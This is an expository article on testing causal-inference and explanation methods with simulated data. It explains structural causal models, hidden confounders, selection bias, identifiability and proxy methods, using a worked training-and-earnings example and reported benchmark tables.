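# Simulated data with a known causal graph and hidden confounders for testing explanation and intervention methods

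## Structural causal models, hidden confounders and selection

Simulated causal data are records that researchers generate from a causal model they wrote themselves. They use such data to test methods that explain why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, and methods that estimate the effect of an action, such as giving a drug or changing a price. Testing either kind of method requires knowing the correct answer. Real-world data rarely include it, since nobody can observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it, but researchers can calculate it from the equations of a simulation.

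Simulation also lets researchers make the test hard in a controlled way. In real records, an unmeasured factor often affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the people in the records may differ from those left out. A researcher can build either flaw into simulated data, hide it from the method being tested, and measure how far the method's answer is from the truth. The vocabulary for this comes from statistics, epidemiology and computer science, and much of it from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

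### Equations, noise and arrows

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, that compute the variable's value from its direct causes and a random noise term. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an SCM as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables that the model determines; a function for each variable the model determines; and a probability distribution over the background variables. To generate one row of data, a computer draws the background values at random from this distribution and then applies the functions, computing causes before their effects.

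A very small SCM will serve as the running example. Let U, e_T and e_Y be independent standard normal variables, that is, bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1. Then let

T = U + e_T

Y = T + 2U + e_Y

The dataset has columns for the treatment T and the outcome Y, but none for U. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) explains its models with a job-training programme, an example that also fits here. T is the amount of training a person takes, Y is later earnings, and U is motivation, which leads people to sign up and also raises their earnings whether or not they sign up. Negative values mean below average.

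The equals signs work in one direction only. The second equation can be rearranged so that T stands alone on the left, but higher earnings do not cause earlier training. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) recounts how the geneticist Sewall Wright addressed this problem in the 1920s by drawing arrows beside his equations. The modern version is the causal graph, a diagram of the SCM with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph for the running example has three arrows: U → T, U → Y and T → Y. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out any direct influence, while an arrow allows an influence of any size. Authors who leave a hidden common cause out of the graph usually draw a two-headed arrow, T ↔ Y, in its place.

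### Seeing, doing and imagining

A question about association is what proportion of people who took aspirin for a headache were free of pain an hour later. A question about intervention is what proportion would be free of pain if everyone with a headache took aspirin. The answers can differ because people who choose to take aspirin may have worse headaches than those who do not. A counterfactual question is about a single episode, such as whether a person whose headache went away after they took aspirin would have recovered without it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges these questions in a hierarchy, with association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not necessarily those above. Bareinboim and colleagues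 later proved that, for almost all SCMs, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to all questions at higher levels.

An intervention, written do(T = t), sets the variable T to the value t regardless of its usual causes. In an SCM, this means replacing the equation for T with T = t and leaving every other equation unchanged. The assumption that the other equations stay the same, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy, holds by construction in a simulation but can fail in the real world, where giving a treatment may also change how the patient behaves or how the outcome is measured.

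A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same case, with the same noise, had a variable been different. Wang and colleagues repeat an example that shows how this differs from an intervention. Somebody offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling heads rather than tails has an expected effect of zero, since either call wins half the time. But given that you called heads and lost, the coin must have come up tails, so calling tails would have won you $10,000.

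### An effect of 1 and a slope of 2

In the running example, do(T = t) replaces the first equation with a constant, so Y = t + 2U + e_Y. Since U and e_Y both average zero, the mean of Y is t. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference in mean outcome between two interventions across a stated population. Here, the ATE of do(T = 1) relative to do(T = 0) is 1. This model is simple enough that the effect is also 1 for each individual. For example, someone with U = 1 and both noise terms at 0 has T = 1 and Y = 3. If that person's T had been 0, Y would have been 2, because their motivation U would still have been 1.

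An analyst who has only the table will probably start by regressing Y on T, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts Y from T. The slope of that line is the covariance of T and Y divided by the variance of T. The variance of T is 1 + 1 = 2. T itself contributes 2 to the covariance, and the path through U contributes another 2, which is twice the covariance of T and U. The slope is therefore 4 / 2 = 2, double the true effect.

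The surplus arises because someone with one more unit of T has, on average, half a unit more of U, and each unit of U adds 2 to Y. Pearl's 2009 survey gives the general rule for variables rescaled to variance 1, which is that the covariance of treatment and outcome equals the effect plus the covariance of their noise terms. Here, treating U as part of the noise gives T the noise term U + e_T and Y the noise term 2U + e_Y, which have a covariance of 2. Without the rescaling, the slope is the effect plus this covariance divided by the variance of T, or 1 + 2/2 = 2.

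Nothing looks wrong with the fitted line. Its residuals, the gaps between the actual and the predicted Y, equal U − e_T + e_Y. Fitting the line always makes their covariance with T exactly zero. Pearl stresses the difference between residuals, which are a product of the analysis, and the noise terms of an SCM, which stand for real factors and may well be correlated with the treatment.

A slope of 2 is right for predicting a stranger's earnings from their training record, because a long record is also a sign of motivation. Deciding whether to send that stranger on another course requires the causal effect of training, which is 1.

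### Confounders, mediators, colliders and plain noise

U is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two recorded variables. It is also called a latent or unobserved confounder. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) introduces confounding with an imaginary study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Bookshelves do not protect gums, but wealthier and better educated people tend to own more books and to see a dentist more often, so socioeconomic position confounds the comparison.

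A variable can be related to a treatment and an outcome without being a confounder. A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect, as knowledge of oral hygiene may lie between a person's social position and their gum health. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting or conditioning on it can make those causes dependent. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed in the analysis, for instance by adding it to a regression. In Pearl's example, two coins are independent, but once somebody reports that at least one shows tails, a head on one guarantees a tail on the other. Ordinary noise enters only one equation.

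The table shows what happens in four small models when an analyst leaves such a variable out of the regression or includes it. In each model, the total effect of T on Y is 1, and U and all the noise terms are independent standard normal variables.

| Extra variable | Model | Slope on T, variable left out | Slope on T, variable included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder U | T = U + e_T; Y = T + 2U + e_Y | 2 | 1 |
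| Mediator M | T = e_T; M = T + e_M; Y = M + e_Y | 1 | 0 |
| Collider C | T = e_T; Y = T + e_Y; C = T + Y + e_C | 1 | 0 |
| Noise e_Y | T = e_T; Y = T + e_Y | 1 | 1 |

Of the three variables, only the confounder biases the estimate when it is left out. Including the mediator M blocks the route by which T affects Y. The resulting estimate of 0 correctly answers a different question, whether T affects Y by any route other than M. Including the collider also makes a real effect disappear from the estimate, but in this case the result is an error. Adding every available column is therefore not a safe strategy.

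Whether to include a variable in an analysis depends on the direction of the causal arrows, which correlations alone do not determine. An old rule of thumb is to suspect that any variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome is a confounder, but Pearl's survey rejects this rule because a mediator passes the same test. In a simulation, the direction of each arrow is known because the designer chose it.

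### Selection bias

Selection bias is distortion that arises when a case's inclusion in the data depends on its variables. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* uses the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Ear infections and throat infections may be unrelated in the general population, but among visitors to the clinic, a person without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection.

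The collider here is attendance at the clinic. An analyst conditions on it just by using the clinic's files, which only include people who attended. Selection therefore leaves rows out of the table, whereas a hidden confounder is a missing column. Epidemiologists traditionally used "selection bias" to mean errors in drawing a representative sample, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) notes that many thought it mainly harmed how well results generalise. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that selection into large health studies, and dropout from them, can also distort associations within the sample.

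### What unlimited data could settle

A causal quantity is identifiable if the stated assumptions and the distribution of the recorded data together determine its value. In Pearl's formal definition, the quantity must have the same value in any two models that satisfy the assumptions and yield the same distribution of recorded data.

If the running example had a column for U and the analyst knew the graph, the effect of T would be identifiable, and regressing Y on T and U would give the correct value, 1. With only T and Y, it is not identifiable, because an SCM with no hidden cause and an effect of 2 can generate exactly the same table. Identifiability is always relative to assumptions, and false assumptions can give a unique but wrong answer. Here, if the analyst assumes that there is no hidden confounder, the effect becomes identifiable, with a value of 2.

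Identifiability does not depend on sample size, because it is defined in terms of the whole distribution, which an analyst could know exactly only with unlimited data. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) states the criterion this way. In a sample of fifty people, the regression slope might be 1.7 or 2.3. In a sample of fifty million, it will be very close to 2, and the analyst will be far more confident in an answer that is still wrong by 1. A Bayesian analyst, who starts from prior beliefs and updates them, can compute an answer whether or not the quantity is identifiable. But if it is not, some uncertainty will generally remain however much data arrive, unless the analyst makes further restrictive assumptions.

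In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) object that a criterion that assumes infinite data offers little guidance to someone with a small sample. Alongside it, they propose calling a quantity computationally identifiable if a computer search finds an estimator that comes within a chosen margin of the truth with a chosen probability, across SCMs drawn from a stated prior distribution. This definition is useful for planning a real analysis, but unlike the older one, it depends on the prior and the search.

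### What a test dataset contains

A simulator consists of the SCM, its noise distributions, and the rules for hiding variables and selecting cases. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025), a test generator, specifies that a causal dataset drawn from a known SCM should contain a causal question, its true answer, the sampled data, the causal graph and the assumptions that the SCM satisfies. The generator can also mark some variables as hidden and drop their columns from the data.

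For the running example, the tester gives the method a table of T and Y, withholds the column for U and the true answer, and may also supply the full graph, part of it or a deliberately wrong one. The question might be the ATE between do(T = 1) and do(T = 0). The ground truth, computed from the simulator's own equations, is 1, so a method that returns 2 has an error of 1. Panayiotou and colleagues stress that how to interpret this error depends on the method's assumptions. If they hold and make the quantity identifiable, the error measures how accurately the method estimates the quantity from a finite sample, but if they fail, as they do for a plain regression here, it measures how badly the method goes wrong without them.

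## How a simulator supplies answers that real data cannot

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that simulated experiments are essential for testing causal methods. Their argument has three premises: nobody observes the same case under two treatments; randomised trials get round this, but they are scarce and give only averages; and no real dataset records what would have happened to a case under the treatment it did not receive. They conclude that researchers must use simulation to grade a method's causal answers. The premise about trials needs the most correction, because a trial supplies more than an average.

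### One outcome per case

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this obstacle the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it, and only one of them happens. In Holland's example, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The year-end test gives a score under one programme, and the child cannot go back and take the other. *Problem of causal inference* treats this as missing data, with at least half of the information needed to calculate each individual effect missing. A larger sample does not help, because each new person adds one known outcome and one unknown one.

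Holland contrasts the pupil with a light switch. Flicking the switch on and off shows both outcomes for the same room, assuming that the room behaves the same way from one moment to the next and that the first flick has no lasting effect on the second. Nobody would trust the result if the light had already been flickering by itself. Laboratory scientists often make assumptions like these, or assume that two carefully prepared specimens are interchangeable, and Holland grants that science has come very far this way. But nobody can test the assumptions directly, because a test would need the missing outcome. They are also implausible for a training course, because a person who has taken it cannot return to the state they were in before.

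### What a randomised trial supplies

Holland's other solution is to estimate the average effect in a population instead of the effect on an individual. The mean of a difference equals the difference between the means, so the average effect is the mean outcome if everybody had the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did. These two means can be estimated from different groups of people, provided that the groups are comparable. In the running example, people who train and people who don't are not comparable, because motivated people take more training. If a coin flip decides who trains, motivation is on average the same in both groups, and the difference between their mean earnings estimates the ATE. Randomisation stops motivation from influencing who trains, just as replacing the equation for T does in an SCM.

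A trial can therefore estimate the true average effect, but the sampling error may be large. In the running example, the variance of Y at any fixed T is 4 + 1 = 5. With 100 people at T = 1 and 100 at T = 0, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(5/100 + 5/100), or about 0.32. This is too large to rank two methods whose errors are 0.1 and 0.2.

Trials are also hard to run. Poinsot and colleagues note that trials are expensive and slow, that researchers cannot randomly assign harmful treatments, and that participants often drop out non-randomly. Follow-up may also be too short. *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (2024) cites oral contraceptives, whose effects researchers could not quantify until they had long-term data collected outside trials.

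Trials can give more than an overall average. Holland points out that researchers can estimate the average effect separately in different subgroups. If these averages differ, the treatment cannot have the same effect on everyone.

A trial also reveals the whole distribution of outcomes in each arm, which limits how many people can have benefited. Suppose that 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do. The share who recover only if treated must then be between 20% and 60%. If it is 60%, the drug prevents recovery in the other 40%. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the tightest possible limits of this kind for the distribution of individual effects. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes the belief that a trial shows exactly how many people benefit as a common misunderstanding, since an exact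 figure requires strong, untestable assumptions.

Random assignment also allows inferences about the size of individual effects. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) reanalyses data on 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who were not, treating exposure within the matched group as random. It concludes with 90% confidence that the fifteenth-largest individual effect was at least 1.09. Such results depend on the choice of test. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines several tests into one and applies it to a trial of a training programme for teachers. The combined test suggests that roughly half of the 164 teachers who took the training benefited, whereas an unlucky choice of single test would have suggested that only a small minority did.

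None of these techniques shows which teachers benefited. In the running example, even an unlimited trial comparing T = 1 with T = 0 would not reveal the individual effects. In that example's model, training raises everyone's outcome by exactly 1. In a rival model, training reverses the influence of everything else, so a person's outcome is 2U + e_Y without training and 1 − (2U + e_Y) with it. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, each arm of the trial has the same distribution of outcomes under both models, and the average effect is still 1, but in the rival model training lowers the outcome for about 41% of people.

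The case for simulation is therefore strongest for individual counterfactuals, because no real test data exist for them, as Poinsot and colleagues stress. For average effects the case is practical, because trials are expensive, scarce and imprecise.

### Computing the effect of an intervention

To find the mean outcome under do(T = 1), the computer replaces the equation for T with T = 1, draws the noise terms at random many times, calculates Y for each draw, and averages the results. It then does the same for do(T = 0) and subtracts that mean from the first. Estimating a quantity from random draws is called a Monte Carlo computation. The running example does not need one because algebra gives the answer of 1 directly, but an SCM with dozens of variables and curved relationships usually can't be solved that way.

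Simulating 10,000 independent draws in each arm of the running example is in effect a trial with 20,000 imaginary participants. The standard error is √(5/10,000 + 5/10,000), or about 0.03, so the estimate might be 0.97 or 1.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.003 would take a hundred times as many draws, which is easy on a computer but infeasible for most trials.

A simulator can also put the same people through both arms. It draws U and e_Y once for each person and uses the same values in both arms. Someone with U = 1 and e_Y = 0.4 has Y = 2.4 when T = 0 and Y = 3.4 when T = 1. The noise cancels, so the difference is exactly 1 for every person, and a single pair of runs is enough to find the effect.

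Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the general formula. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes in the two arms, the variance of the estimated effect from M pairs of runs is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M

In the running example, independent draws make the covariance zero, so the variance of the estimate is 10/M. Shared noise makes the covariance 5, which reduces the variance to zero. Some error remains when the effect varies between people. If each person's effect were 1 + V, with V another standard normal variable, 10,000 pairs would give a standard error of 0.01. Sharing noise can also make the estimate less precise than independent draws would. In the rival model where training reverses the influence of everything else, the covariance is −5, and the standard error with 10,000 pairs rises to about 0.045.

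Keeping the noise the same takes careful programming. A computer takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence, which depends on a starting value called the seed. Modellers usually give both runs the same seed and assume this gives them the same noise. Buffalo and colleagues show how this fails in a simulated epidemic with a vaccine that does nothing. For each vaccinated person, the program draws one extra number to decide whether the vaccine works. Every later event, such as a contact or a recovery, then uses a number that went to a different event in the run without the vaccine, so the two epidemics diverge.

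When the same event draws different random numbers in two runs, averages over many runs remain correct, but individual-level comparisons do not. The vaccine may seem to have kept a person healthy when only the random numbers changed. Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as a contact between two particular people on a particular day, so that the order of events no longer matters. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) instead assigns each simulated person a numbered slot in a list of random draws. Two people who share a slot get the same draws, which can create unwanted correlations. Simulating a treatment that has no effect is a good test of either scheme. If any outcome changes, the random numbers are misaligned, although two identical runs do not prove that they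 are always aligned.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

A counterfactual is about one particular case, so it must be computed with that case's own noise values rather than new draws. Pearl's standard procedure has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. For a person recorded with T = 1 and Y = 3, a counterfactual is the value Y would have had without the training, at T = 0.

1. Infer the noise. Since Y = T + 2U + e_Y, the record implies that 2U + e_Y = 2.
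2. Change the equation. Replace T = U + e_T with T = 0.
3. Recompute. With the same noise, Y = 0 + 2 = 2.

The regression line from the running example gives a different answer. It predicts Y = 2 at T = 1, so this person is 1 above the line. An analyst who assumes the person would also be 1 above the line at T = 0 gets Y = 1, and so concludes that training added 2 units of earnings, when it added only 1.

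We cannot tell from the record exactly how motivated this person is. Both U = 1 with e_Y = 0 and U = 0.5 with e_Y = 1 are consistent with the record. Given the equations, the best estimate of U is 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.41. That uncertainty does not affect the answer here, because the answer depends only on the sum 2U + e_Y, which the record determines.

In some models, a record of what happened is not enough to determine what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that a computer decides whether someone catches an infection by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An unvaccinated person is infected if the number is below 0.3, and a vaccinated person if it is below 0.1. The record shows an unvaccinated person who caught the infection, so the number was below 0.3. The vaccine would have prevented the infection only if the number was also at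 least 0.1. The probability of that is 0.2/0.3, or two in three, and the record does not support a more definite answer.

The simulator can store the noise for every row, so the tester does not have to infer anything. A stored value of 0.17 means the vaccine would have prevented the infection, and a value of 0.05 means it would not have. Buffalo and colleagues use a model of this kind to sort infections into preventable and unavoidable ones, which nobody can do with real records.

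The method being tested receives only the recorded columns, usually without the equations. This matters even for the person with T = 1 and Y = 3. The SCM with an effect of 2 and no hidden cause generates the same table, but there the same three steps give Y = 1 instead of Y = 2.

A method may therefore be unable to match the answers computed from stored noise. In the infection example, the stored answer is yes or no, while the best answer from the record is a probability of two in three. A tester who scores against stored answers should expect some error even from a perfect method. Scoring against the probability avoids this error, but the tester must compute the probability first.

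### Where the computed truth is approximate

One way to compute it is to simulate a large population, keep the people who match the record, and recompute their outcomes with the treatment changed. This works well when every variable has only a few possible values. With continuous variables, almost no simulated person will have exactly T = 1 and Y = 3. In the running example, about 17 people in 10,000 come within 0.1 of both values, and their recomputed outcomes at T = 0 range from 1.8 to 2.2 instead of all being 2. A wider window includes more people, but they match less closely. The generator that Panayiotou and colleagues built gives closer matches more weight, but the result is still an approximation. If the condition describes something that can never happen in the model, the question has no answer.

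Generated text adds another source of randomness. Researchers who test explanations of language models may have one model write a CV from a list of traits, then change a trait and have it write the CV again. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so some of the difference between the two texts may have nothing to do with the trait. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) removes this randomness by fixing all the other inputs and turning off random word choice, which makes the counterfactual text exact for its simulator.

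### Checking the simulator

The code may also contain mistakes, such as equations that don't match the published graph or an intervention that fails to cut a variable off from its causes. The rules of causal inference help find such errors because they give equalities that must hold in any SCM with a given graph. Panayiotou and colleagues, for example, checked their generator at the levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals.

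For association, a graph implies that certain variables are independent. If T affects Y only through a mediator M, and nothing else connects them, T and Y should be unrelated among cases with the same M. For interventions, the rules determine when acting and observing give the same result. In the running example, among people with the same motivation U, those with T = 1 should earn the same on average as they would under do(T = 1). Forcing Y to a value should leave the distribution of T unchanged, since earnings do not cause earlier training. For counterfactuals, setting a variable to the value it already had must change nothing, so the person with T = 1 and Y = 3 must still have Y = 3 after do(T = 1).

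Checks on independence and on interventions compare random samples, so at the usual 5% threshold even a correct simulator will fail about one comparison in twenty by chance. The counterfactual check involves no sampling, so a single mismatch means there is a bug. Passing every check shows only that the code is consistent with its own model, which may still be unrealistic.

For a small model, the tester can also check the program's output against a hand calculation. If the program returns an ATE of 2 for the running example, it probably selected the people who already had T = 1 instead of setting T to 1 for everyone.

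## Building hidden confounders into the data

A tester can build a hidden confounder into simulated data in two ways. In the explicit construction, the tester writes an equation for the common cause, simulates it with the other variables, and then deletes its column. The running example uses this construction, so the analyst receives T and Y but not motivation U. In the implicit construction, the tester gives two recorded variables correlated noise without simulating a common cause. A causal graph shows this correlation as a two-headed arrow.

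### Deleting a column or correlating the noise

*Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) uses the explicit construction to test causal discovery methods, which try to recover a causal graph from data. Its random graphs have 20 recorded variables and 0, 4 or 8 hidden ones, which the simulator generates but does not save. The simulation in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) has two hidden variables with fixed effects. One affects two recorded variables with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The other has coefficients of −0.5 and 0.4, so increasing it lowers one of its two variables and raises the other.

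To build the running example implicitly, the tester would write T = n_T and Y = T + n_Y, and draw n_T and n_Y together from a normal distribution with variances 2 and 5 and covariance 2. The terms U + e_T and 2U + e_Y have the same variances and covariance, so the new simulator generates the same distribution of T and Y as the old one. It also gives the same causal answers. The mean of Y under do(T = 1) is still 1, and the person with T = 1 and Y = 3 would have had Y = 2 without the training.

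The implicit version has no U, however, so a tester needs the explicit version to find the effect among highly motivated people, or to see how well a method would do if it had the missing column. Sun, Misra and colleagues (2025) say in *Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis* that the main advantage of the implicit version is that the number of settings depends only on the recorded variables, not on how many are hidden.

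### The graph over the recorded variables

A tester who uses the explicit construction knows the full graph, but a method that sees only the recorded columns can at best recover a graph over those columns. The standard way to reduce one graph to the other is latent projection, which Pearl and Verma introduced in 1991. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives the rules for removing a single hidden variable U:

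- If U causes both A and B, join A and B with a two-headed arrow.
- If A causes U and U causes B, draw an arrow from A to B.
- If a two-headed arrow joins A and U, and U causes B, join A and B with a two-headed arrow.

Every edge between recorded variables stays. The full definition in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends these rules to paths that run through several hidden variables.

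In the running example, only the first rule applies, and the result is T → Y and T ↔ Y. Now suppose the table also records the quality of a person's school, S, and good schools raise motivation. The second rule adds the arrows S → T and S → Y. The arrow S → Y means only that some route from S to Y passes through no other recorded variable, so schools need not affect earnings directly.

Under the same rules, deleting a column does not always create a hidden confounder. If U were a mediator between T and Y, removing it would leave an ordinary arrow from T to Y and cause no bias. If U were only an effect of recorded variables, removing it would add no confounding. A simulator that hides columns at random can therefore produce data with many hidden variables and little confounding.

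Latent projection keeps all the independences among the recorded variables that the full graph implies, as *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) explains, but it loses other information. For example, if two-headed arrows join every pair among three recorded variables, all three may share one hidden cause, or each pair may have a separate one. Only a cause shared by all three can make them almost identical. The same paper cites a 2016 result by Evans that graphs of this type do not capture some inequality constraints that hidden variables impose on the data.

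Correlated noise and explicit hidden variables are not always interchangeable. *On the causal interpretation of acyclic mixed graphs under multivariate normality* (2013) shows that for some graphs with two-headed arrows, correlated noise allows a wider range of distributions than any single hidden-variable graph does. A two-headed arrow may also represent a dependence that selection created, so its meaning depends on how the author defines it.

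### Strength is not a single number

Many tests compare "weak" and "strong" confounding. In the running example, two coefficients control the strength. Let

T = aU + e_T

Y = T + cU + e_Y

The variance of T is now a² + 1, and the path through U adds ac to the covariance of T and Y. The slope is therefore 1 + ac/(a² + 1), so the bias is ac/(a² + 1). The table shows the bias for several settings, along with two other measures of strength.

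| a | c | Bias of the slope | Correlation of the noise terms aU + e_T and cU + e_Y | Bias per standard deviation of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2.83 |

The bias grows in proportion to c, but it grows with a only up to a = 1 and then shrinks. At a = 3, motivation accounts for 90% of the variation in training, but training also varies far more than at a = 1. Someone with one more unit of training therefore has on average only 0.3 more units of motivation, compared with 0.5 at a = 1. The figure is also 0.3 at a = 1/3, because most of the variation in training is then noise.

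The other two measures keep rising as *a* goes from 1 to 3. Increasing *a* alone may therefore make the problem harder or easier, depending on whether the score measures error per unit of treatment or per standard deviation. A paper has to state both coefficients and the noise variances to make its test reproducible.

### Flaws in a common recipe

In the implicit construction, a tester cannot choose the covariances of the noise terms freely. If three noise terms each had variance 1 and every pair had covariance −0.9, their sum would have variance 3 − 5.4 = −2.4, but a variance cannot be negative. A common recipe avoids this by choosing the covariances first and then setting each term's variance to 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its covariances with the other terms.

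Sun and colleagues show that this recipe excludes many possible models. Suppose five variables share one cause equally, so every pair of noise terms has covariance w. Under the recipe, each variance is then 1 + 4w, and each correlation is w/(1 + 4w). The correlation is 0.2 when w = 1 and 0.249 when w = 100, and it stays below 1/4 however strong the cause is. By contrast, in the explicit construction, five variables of the form 3U + e have pairwise correlations of 0.9.

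This is because the recipe produces the same covariances as a separate hidden cause for each pair, with effects of equal size on both variables. Each new cause adds to a variable's variance without affecting most of its covariances. The restriction matters even with two variables. If the recipe generates the noise for T and Y, the bias of the slope is w/(1 + w) for any positive w. This is always below 1, so the recipe cannot produce the running example, where the bias is exactly 1.

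Sun and colleagues state the general restriction in terms of the largest eigenvalue of the noise correlation matrix, which measures how much variation a single shared pattern can explain. In principle this eigenvalue can be as large as the number of variables, but it cannot exceed 2 when the recipe gives all the noise terms the same variance. For five variables with pairwise correlations of 0.9 it is 4.6, so the recipe cannot produce that noise with equal variances.

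They also criticise the usual procedure for adding two-headed arrows only between variables that do not affect each other, even indirectly. This rules out the running example, because T affects Y. The restriction comes from ancestral graphs, a simplified type of graph that some causal discovery methods return. An ancestral graph allows at most one edge between two variables, so the graph for the running example has only T → Y. T and Y are still confounded, but a simulator that starts from an ancestral graph and adds correlated noise only where the graph has a two-headed arrow will never generate that confounding.

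The usual procedure also assumes that hidden variables have no causes. In reality, a recorded variable such as school quality may affect a hidden one such as motivation. Adjusting for school quality would then remove part of the confounding, but no method can benefit from this in a test without such cases.

Sun and colleagues propose going back to the explicit construction. Their simulator generates a complete graph in blocks of variables, so some parts can be denser than others. It then hides some of the variables, including ones that have causes of their own, and uses an algorithm to derive the ancestral graph from the complete one. They prove that this approach covers every model that the implicit construction can generate. Covering every model does not determine how often the simulator should draw each kind, which also affects a method's average score.

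### Proxies for the hidden cause

Recorded data often contain proxies for a hidden confounder, which are variables that carry information about it. For example, a score on a questionnaire about work habits can be a proxy for motivation. Suppose the table for the running example has two such scores, W and Z, each equal to U plus its own standard normal error.

Adding W to the regression of Y on T reduces the slope from 2 to 1.67, and adding both scores reduces it to 1.5. Some bias remains because the scores measure motivation imperfectly, and T still carries information about the rest. Proximal causal inference, a family of methods that give proxies different roles, can remove the bias completely. In this linear example it takes three steps:

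1. Regress W on T and Z. Both coefficients are 1/3.
2. Regress Y on T and Z. The coefficients are 5/3 for T and 2/3 for Z.
3. Compare the coefficients of Z. Since Z is related to Y and W only through motivation, the ratio of 2/3 to 1/3 shows that a unit of motivation adds 2 to Y for each 1 it adds to W. Subtract twice the coefficient of T in step 1 from its coefficient in step 2, which leaves 5/3 − 2/3 = 1, the true effect.

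The method works only if the proxies fit their roles. Z may affect the treatment but must not affect the outcome except through the treatment. W may affect the outcome, but neither the treatment nor Z may affect W. If people filled in questionnaire W after the course, and each unit of training raised their score by half a point, the same three steps would give an estimated effect of 0.

The proxies must also be informative enough. As Z becomes noisier, both of its coefficients approach zero, and their ratio becomes very unstable in a finite sample. When the relationships are nonlinear, an integral equation replaces the ratio, and small errors in the data can cause large errors in its solution.

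Measurement error means that the table records the treatment or outcome inaccurately. A proxy is in a sense a noisy measurement of U, but measurement error is a different flaw from hidden confounding and needs no hidden common cause. Random error in Y makes the slope less precise but leaves it correct on average, while random error in T pulls the slope towards zero. Combining measurement error with hidden confounding can hide both. If the records of T in the running example contain random error with variance 2, the slope is 4/(2 + 2) = 1, so a plain regression gives the right answer by accident.

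### Varying strength and proxy quality

In *PROXIMALFM*, Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) present a neural network that takes a table with proxies and estimates the treatment effect for people with given recorded characteristics. They trained it on simulated tables from many SCMs whose proxies fit their roles, and tested it on partly real data. From each of twelve real datasets, they took five columns as recorded characteristics and another five, with added noise, as the hidden confounders. They simulated the proxies, the treatment and the outcome.

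The test has eight settings, which combine linear or nonlinear equations, weak or strong confounding, and weak or strong proxies. Under weak confounding, the confounders' coefficients are 0.35 in the treatment equation and 0.5 in the outcome equation. Under strong confounding, they are 1.25 and 1.5. The hidden confounders account for 20% of the variance in a weak proxy and 80% in a strong one, before the recorded characteristics add their influence. Each setting has 36 tables, three from each real dataset.

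The scores below are for tables of 2,048 rows. A score of 0 is perfect, and a method that predicted the true average effect for everyone would score 1. CausalPFN is a neural network that assumes no hidden confounding. The P-learner is an earlier proximal method, here combined with a neural network for tables.

| Equations | Confounding | Proxies | CausalPFN without proxies | CausalPFN with proxies as ordinary columns | P-learner | ProximalFM |
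|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weak | Weak | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.334 | 0.241 |
| Linear | Weak | Strong | 0.246 | 0.167 | 0.308 | 0.217 |
| Linear | Strong | Weak | 1.255 | 0.946 | 0.939 | 0.834 |
| Linear | Strong | Strong | 1.255 | 0.285 | 0.420 | 0.302 |
| Nonlinear | Weak | Weak | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.572 |
| Nonlinear | Weak | Strong | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.553 | 0.546 |
| Nonlinear | Strong | Weak | 1.372 | 1.127 | 1.037 | 1.029 |
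| Nonlinear | Strong | Strong | 1.372 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.620 |

When confounding is weak, ignoring the proxies does little harm. When confounding and proxies are both strong, treating the proxies as ordinary columns works about as well as the specialised methods. ProximalFM had the best average score only when confounding was strong and proxies were weak. With nonlinear equations, it barely beat the P-learner in that setting, and every method did worse than predicting the true average effect for everyone.

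That last ranking also depends on the size of the table. With 8,192 rows, the P-learner's score in the hardest setting improved to 0.660, while ProximalFM reached only 0.964. Muller and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained ProximalFM on tables of at most 2,048 rows. ProximalFM's uncertainty estimates were about right on tables from its own training simulator, but they were too narrow on the partly real data, increasingly so as the tables grew.

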